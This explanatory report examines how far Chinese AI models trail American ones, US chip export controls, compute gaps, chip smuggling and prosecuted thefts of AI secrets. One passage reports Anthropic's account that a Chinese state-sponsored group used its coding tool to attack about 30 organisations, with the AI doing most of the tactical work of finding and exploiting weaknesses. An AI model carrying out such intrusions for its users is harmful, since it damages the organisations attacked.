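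Price is the main attraction of Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven CAISI benchmarks. A model that is cheaper per word can still cost more to use. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but it cost more on Artificial Analysis' office tasks because it worked on them for so long.

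For many jobs, a lag of a few months hardly matters. A company that sorts invoices with AI needs a model that does it reliably and cheaply, and one that is a few months old may be good enough. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, expects their share of such repetitive work to grow. A lead matters more for work that only the newest models can do, such as finding unknown software flaws or helping to design the next model.

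### Is the gap closing?

By December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the tests of the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives V3 a composite score of 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. But OpenAI had already moved ahead in September by releasing the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind OpenAI's. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then.

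Chinese developers then lost ground. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American ones. By the end of the year the lag on Epoch AI's index had reached eight months. CAISI found the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

Many people changed their minds in the summer of 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for coding by AI agents in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July. Flanders-China describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Raschka's index, however, puts K3 95 days behind at the time Moonshot released its weights. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind and more likely six.

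K3.1 Pro then cut the lag at release to 64 days. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max followed in mid-November, but Alibaba did not publish its weights, so Raschka's comparison does not cover it and there is no comparable figure for its lag. Alibaba said that the model rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's, as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

From R1 to K3.1 Pro, the lag varied between about two and eight months. The evidence fits a fairly steady lag with some narrowing since the summer of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute also sees a slow narrowing, and put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. On Epoch AI's index, however, the average lag of open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The evidence for a real narrowing comes largely from K3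 and K3.1 Pro, and another run of private tests like CAISI's could weaken it.

Chinese developers had to speed up a great deal just to stay the same number of months behind. Epoch AI found in another analysis that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. In a passage that 4o4-ai quotes, Lambert finds it "surprising" that closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. But faster progress also makes each month of lag a bigger difference in ability. Mowshowitz says K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now."

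Forecasts disagree about whether the gap will narrow or widen. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can do doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Newer evidence makes this less likely. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that its models' ability at well-defined tasks may be improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (Wu, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful to readers, so outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion. If METR is right, and other American companies have sped up as much, closed models are already improving faster than Mozilla estimates. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under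 threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

All of these figures describe a race in which both countries go at full speed. The gap would not necessarily shrink by a month for every month that American companies slowed down, because some Chinese progress depends on American models and chips. For that reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026) that people planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

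## What speeds Chinese AI up, and what holds it back?

Chinese developers have the engineers, data and electricity to build frontier models, but they cannot get enough advanced chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, and that the United States leads only in computing power. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. Chips are the one input that Washington can withhold, so export controls are the main alternative to developing AI at full speed. This matters for premise 5 of the competition argument, that no other policy would keep the lead at a smaller sacrifice.

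### Electricity, researchers, money and state policy

China's abundant, cheap electricity is an advantage because AI data centres use so much power, with American ones reaching a gigawatt. Chinese companies can afford to run weaker chips in larger numbers, but only if they can get the chips. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that American data centres are still much more cost-efficient, and that performance would become extremely close only if China could freely buy Nvidia's H200 chip.

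The two countries seem roughly level on researchers. Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories "world-class". Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that China has very talented engineers, power and capital, and lacks only the hardware. Anthropic and McGuire both want strict export controls, and praise for Chinese engineers makes chips look decisive, so their statements alone are not strong evidence. The models are better evidence, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute, though some of that progress comes from distillation.

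American technology companies far outspend Chinese ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. McGuire puts the ratio of American to Chinese cloud companies' spending at seven to one, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of nine to one by 2027.

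McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get chips. If so, lack of money is not a separate constraint, and Chinese spending would jump if chips became available. Chan lists limited capital as a separate constraint, particularly for start-ups. Anthropic's scenario paper agrees with Chan, which seems to conflict with Chhabra's remark that China has the capital.

The Chinese state does more than the American one to direct investment and spread AI. According to Anthropic, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. It launched its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and a national chip investment fund years before the United States restricted chip sales to China. Beijing also prioritises "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Its AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy, but this may not help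 Chinese developers catch up, because every factory or ministry that runs a model uses chips that a developer could have used for training.

### What the export controls cover

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, and restricted chipmaking equipment. The package also drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay that opposes the controls. A later rule changed the performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, to the controls.

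US export policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide and restricted the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April but later allowed them again, and in December it approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power.

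The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the H200 decision could permit exports of up to a million chips, giving Chinese developers about four times the compute that China could manufacture that year. McGuire found that selling China three million H200s would give it more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Beijing stopped those sales itself. Chinese customs agents were told to block the H200, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from the chip in China, according to the newsletter AI Central. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August by the market researcher TrendForce, mentioned reports that China might relent but still described shipments as highly uncertain.

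All these rules restricted the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

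Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to deliver advanced American chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed added up over all the chips. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of its newer B200s, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings.

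The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". At the same time the department formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

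### Lithography and memory

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into the same area. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and American and allied export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower, more expensive and more likely to go wrong.

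Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold lead in density until 2030, because Chinese-made advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive before then.

Chip design, size and clock speed widen the difference. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's best chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, but only about 3.4 times as fast per dollar, because Huawei's chip probably costs half as much. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei's software is also less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, and went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to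 finish.

Chinese chips were catching up until recently. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the speed gap had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold, comparing Nvidia's B200 with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Some of that progress relied on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. McGuire writes that it illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

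For now, the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than lithography does. This memory consists of stacked chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else, but Huawei cannot turn that many dies into finished chips without enough memory.

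Before the December 2024 restrictions, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, half of them with a slower kind of memory. By its estimate, another 430,000 will use the stockpile or memory that smugglers brought in during 2025, 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

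Production in China is growing fast from this low base, but if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei produces 12% to 18% as much compute in 2030 as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### How large is the compute gap?

The best-known estimate is that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic cites the figure as a plain forecast, but McGuire reached it with assumptions about Huawei that he calls "very aggressive", including two million chips in 2026. His median case gives under 3%. Epoch AI's later estimate is just under 4%, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. (An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100.)

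Other estimates cover whole countries. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought compares the two countries' total AI compute, and also that of one leading laboratory in each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has access to. The Institute for Progress looks only at compute produced in 2026, and David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, uses its estimates to compare Huawei's output with all American production.

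| Source | What it compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | 4% at most, under 3% in the median case |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | Just under 4% |
| Feith | Huawei's output and all US output in 2026 | 1% to 2% |
| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026, without chip exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times as much for the US |
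| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026, with unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 times as much for the US |
| Anthropic | Compute available to each country if the US tightens its controls | About 11 to 1 |
| Parrack | All AI compute in each country | About 9 to 1 |
| Parrack | One leading laboratory in each country | About 3.5 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | China's share of the world's AI compute | About one eighth |

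The 4% figure compares a year of Huawei's production with a year of Nvidia's, not China's total compute with America's. It leaves out the chips that China already owns, imports, smuggles or rents, those of other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, and those that Google and Amazon design for their own use. Chips last for years, so a developer planning a training run today cares about the total stock. Annual production changes that stock over time. If Nvidia keeps making 25 times as much compute as Huawei and little of Nvidia's output reaches China, the 9 to 1 ratio will grow.

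Anthropic's ratio of 11 to 1 is one study's forecast of what stricter controls could achieve. ChinaTalk's share suggests a smaller gap than Parrack's. If China has an eighth of the world's compute, the ratio must be below 7 to 1, because other countries have some of the rest. The widest range in the table comes from American policy. Unrestricted H200 sales could have reduced an American advantage of more than 20 to 1 in new chips to near parity.

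A ratio of compute can be converted roughly into a delay. According to McGuire, the compute in a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If Chinese compute grows as fast, a developer with g times less compute can do a training run of a given size later by

delay in months = 12 × ln(g) / ln(4.2).

This gives a delay of about 18 months for Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1, and about 10 months for a ratio of 3.5 to 1. The smaller ratio is more relevant, because no American company can use the whole country's chips. Both delays are longer than the three to eight months by which Chinese models trail, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference through more efficient methods, distillation or chips left out of the estimates.

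### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

In the largest smuggling case, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges in court.

In another case, American authorities are still conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. They suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed was an Nvidia customer until June 2025, when Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November over his ties to Megaspeed's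 former chief, and the board reinstated him 11 days later.

Huang then told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary rather than an investigation, claims that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have nevertheless reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

Epoch AI's tally of alleged diverted or missing chips comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute that China had legally imported or made at home. Epoch AI says the true total could be higher or lower. Courts have not yet confirmed most of the allegations, and some smuggling presumably never came to light.

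Smuggling chips breaks export law, but it is not theft of intellectual property. The smuggler normally pays for the chips, and Nvidia keeps its designs secret. So evidence that a Chinese company trained a model on smuggled chips is not evidence that it stole an American company's technology.

For years, the export rules allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. McGuire wrote after the H200 decision that American controls permitted these companies to rent chips through the cloud but not to own them. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. When the Commerce Department issued its November rule, it also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" claims about whether such arrangements had been legal in the past.

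The best-known accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy at the White House, wrote on social media that Moonshot had obtained servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to China, and had also used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said that Moonshot had broken export rules (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

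This was an official's public accusation, not a criminal charge, and Kratsios's word "likely" shows he was not sure what Moonshot had used the chips for. The accusation also combines two claims with different legal consequences, because buying restricted servers is a more obvious breach than renting time on someone else's. The Information, a technology news outlet, separately reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development, according to Cornelißen. That supports the claim that Moonshot used overseas chips, but not that it did so illegally.

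### Do the controls work?

The most recent evidence that they do comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next big model. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

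The report relies on anonymous sources, one of whom blamed the delay at Z.ai partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The November rule cannot have caused that delay, since it had been in force for only a week. Moonshot's doubled interval is a conditional prediction. Shortages can also make developers more efficient as well as slower. That same week, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

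Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint attributes such delays to American chip controls. Data-centre operators in Asia have started to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests they expect the new rule to be effective.

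If the delays happen, they could matter more than a modest slowdown in the United States. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matches an American model from September 2026. If no Chinese developer released anything better until July 2027, the measured lag would reach ten months.

Critics reply that the controls push China to build a chip industry that the United States cannot control. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% before the restrictions to 55% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. By 2026 its share was zero, and Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market.

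The Cairo Review essay adds that the controls cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, by its estimate, and that China retaliated by limiting rare earths and other minerals. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that extending the controls to third countries, as the November rule does, would "accomplish little except isolating U.S. companies" from the world market.

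But Huawei can dominate sales in China and still produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. The critics have a stronger argument about the future. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find the faults in its software, and Epoch AI thinks this could help Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest.

Chhabra answers that China would have built its own chips anyway. He says that after the first Trump administration acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, Beijing decided it could not depend on American technology, and that Chinese industrial policy has long been to buy a product only until Chinese companies can make it. China's refusal of H200 chips, which Washington was willing to sell, fits this view. But McGuire reads the earlier refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. If so, Beijing still wants American hardware, and the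 controls are keeping something valuable from it.

Both sides could be right about different years. The controls leave China short of compute now, but they probably give Chinese companies more reason to replace American chips later, and more revenue to do it with. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the shortage will last until at least 2030, when Huawei plans its first AI chips with stacked layers of circuits. Stacking fits in more transistors without better lithography machines. The controls will hold China back when it matters most if the most important advances in AI come before then, but in the 2030s China may have a chip industry that American rules cannot restrict.

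## Which thefts of AI secrets have been proved?

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets for Chinese companies, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about its AI supercomputers. China is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of an American frontier model. The other accusations mostly concern self-driving cars and ordinary chips, and several never led to a conviction.

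Theft matters to the competition argument because it can shrink the American lead no matter how fast American companies work. If theft accounts for a large part of Chinese progress, better security might protect the lead with fewer downsides than developing AI at full speed.

### What a thief could take

Model weights would be the most immediately valuable secret to steal. A Chinese developer could run the model the same day, retrain it for its own purposes and remove the safeguards. China's lag would disappear until the victim produced a better model. But the thief would still need chips to serve many users, and the weights would not include instructions for building the next model.

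Weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, so a company can make theft harder by limiting how fast data can leave its servers and watching for large transfers.

Training methods could stay useful for longer, because a rival can apply them to every later model. They are harder to guard, since an engineer can remember a method's main idea and take it to a new job. The law lets people keep their general skills when they change employers, but it is often unclear whether something they know is a general skill or a trade secret. Source code saves a rival engineering time, but much of it works only with the owner's other systems.

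Even a perfect copy of an advanced chip design would be of limited use to a Chinese company, because it would struggle to find a factory that could make the chip. Knowledge of how to make thousands of chips work together is more useful to companies that have to rely on larger numbers of weaker chips.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Theft of trade secrets is one of two crimes created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without permission. They must also prove that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner.

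To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. A private company in China does not count. The foreign government need not have ordered the theft, though. Ding argued before his trial that espionage requires a foreign sponsor, but Judge Vince Chhabria found "no requirement" of that kind in the statute, Courthouse News reported.

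Each count of theft carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, compared with 15 years and $5 million for espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The thief's intentions matter less for the American lead than they do in court. The lead shrinks if a private Chinese developer applies a useful stolen secret, even if the thief only wanted money, but stays the same if stolen files go to a government agency that never uses them.

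The main accusations about AI secrets differ a good deal in how far anyone has proved them:

| Accused | Material | Status | Link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Files on AI chips and supercomputers | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage, appealing | His own start-up in China |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Circuit-board design for a self-driving car | Admitted | Planned job at a Chinese carmaker |
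| Two other Apple engineers | Self-driving files and code | Charged in 2019 and 2023 | Jobs with Chinese companies |
| A Tesla engineer | Self-driving source code | Admitted copying, denied theft, settled a civil suit | Job at a Chinese carmaker |
| An OpenAI engineer | Talk in an executive meeting room | Charged, pleaded not guilty | None alleged |
| Hackers whom Anthropic detected | Credentials and data from various organisations | Alleged | Chinese state sponsorship |

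### The Google case

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. In spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes. Over about a year he transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages.

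Only some of this material was trade secrets. Prosecutors counted 105 secret documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions more than 2,000 pages containing secrets. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card for fast communication between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

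While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive. He promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

Prosecutors charged Ding only with theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but on 20 August Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand.

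The espionage case failed largely because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from after the thefts described to the jury. Prosecutors had said at trial that he stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. In autumn 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and planned to help two state-controlled organisations with computing projects. Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September. Prosecutors pointed out that he had downloaded the files again in December, but they had not argued at trial that this download was a theft.

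Chhabria also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Two months earlier, the judge had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent to help a foreign government.

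On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months in prison for stealing secrets about detecting missile launches, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

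On 19 October the government imposed sanctions on Ding's company Zhisuan, the Chinese investment company MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law against significant theft of American trade secrets. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The State Department accuses the five of taking part in the theft or supporting it, but no jury has convicted MiraclePlus. Ding is appealing his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

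No public evidence shows that the files helped a Chinese developer build a better model. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury still found that Ding had stolen the secrets, but the case does little to explain why Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

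### Cars, a hidden microphone and a hacking campaign

The self-driving cases are older. Xiaolang Zhang left Apple in 2018, saying he planned to work for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Federal agents arrested him at San Jose airport before a flight to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing a trade secret, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 days in prison. Prosecutors charged a second Apple engineer in 2019 and a third, who had already left for China, in 2023. Tesla sued a former engineer who had gone to Xpeng. He admitted copying source code to a personal account but denied stealing it, and the two sides settled in 2021.

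Secrets about self-driving cars are AI secrets in a broad sense, since the cars use AI to recognise objects and choose a path. But these secrets would not help anyone train a frontier language model. The cases are better evidence that employees are often tempted to take files to a new job than that a state is running a campaign against AI laboratories.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 looked closer to espionage against a frontier developer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a circuit board and microphone behind a television in an executive meeting room, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The only charge, intercepting oral communications, carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly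 hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

The alleged foreign link is to Saudi Arabia, not China. According to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, prosecutors said that the engineer, a Saudi citizen, seemed to have "considerable support from a foreign government", and that a Saudi military official had paid for the engineer's wife and son to leave the country after his arrest. His lawyers say, in the same article, that the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. They describe the military official as a relative by marriage, according to 凤凰网. The engineer was out on bond by 25 November, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

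Anthropic has accused the Chinese state more directly. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025, including major technology companies. The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses, while people made the strategic decisions. Anthropic had "high confidence" in this account, but no court has tested it. The statement does not mention any theft of weights or training methods in the attacks.

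Chhabra also says that Chinese developers extract trade secrets through distillation. Whether copying a model's answers amounts to stealing a trade secret is a separate legal question from whether Ding stole Google's files.

### Could China steal a frontier model's weights?

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. If it does notice, it may keep quiet, and the government may do the same to protect its sources. A Chinese intelligence service could also use a stolen model privately without giving it to a commercial developer.

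Chinese companies probably don't regularly get the newest American weights, because the models they release trail the best American ones by months. A company with a copy of the best American model would have little reason to release a worse one, except to hide the theft.

In 2024 the think tank RAND published a five-level scale for how securely a company protects its AI models' weights from theft. A company at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and at level 2 it can stop professional hackers who make modest, opportunistic attempts. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5 without help from national security agencies.

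In October 2026 Parrack wrote that frontier laboratories were still not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help. Parrack cites RAND's 2024 report for this, so the evidence is older than the judgement. Outsiders have trouble measuring progress since 2024, partly because a detailed public account of a laboratory's defences would also help an attacker.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying methods or distilling models. In that case, faster development would give thieves a better model to steal, while slower development would give companies time to improve their security. A supporter of full speed can answer that Anthropic or OpenAI could hire more security staff without slowing research, but some other security measures do slow it. For example, if only a few people may handle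 the weights, engineers have to wait for approval to run some experiments.

### The prosecutions that failed

In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and related crimes. Many of its cases against academics concerned undeclared ties to China. According to the American Institute of Physics, the department argued that hiding such ties was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything. Critics said the department was prosecuting people with no bad intent for minor administrative failures. The department ended the programme in 2022.

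Anming Hu, a Chinese-born engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, became the best-known example. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his work with a Chinese university from NASA. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the jury deadlocked in 2021 and the judge then acquitted him because there was no evidence that he meant to deceive the agency. By then Hu had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest.

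The fear spread well beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Chhabra, who wants tougher measures against China, says that the United States "benefits enormously" from attracting foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals. If prosecutors frighten such people away, some will legally take their skills to Chinese laboratories, which could shrink the American lead.

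Cases against Chinese state-owned companies have failed too. In 2018 prosecutors charged the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics, over secrets belonging to the American memory manufacturer Micron. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua after a non-jury trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. But United Microelectronics had already pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine.

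In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against the Pangang Group companies a week into their trial, after more than a decade of litigation. Pangang was the first Chinese state-owned company that American prosecutors had charged under the 1996 act. The department gave no reason and cannot bring the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

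Prosecutors can be selective even when the theft is real, and Chhabria suspected they had been in Ding's case. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

The number of cases is a poor measure of how much China steals. In 2020 the FBI's director said that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*. But that figure counts investigations, some of which find no crime, and counterintelligence covers much more than trade secrets. The FBI will also open more cases if it assigns more agents to China, even if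 the amount of theft stays the same.

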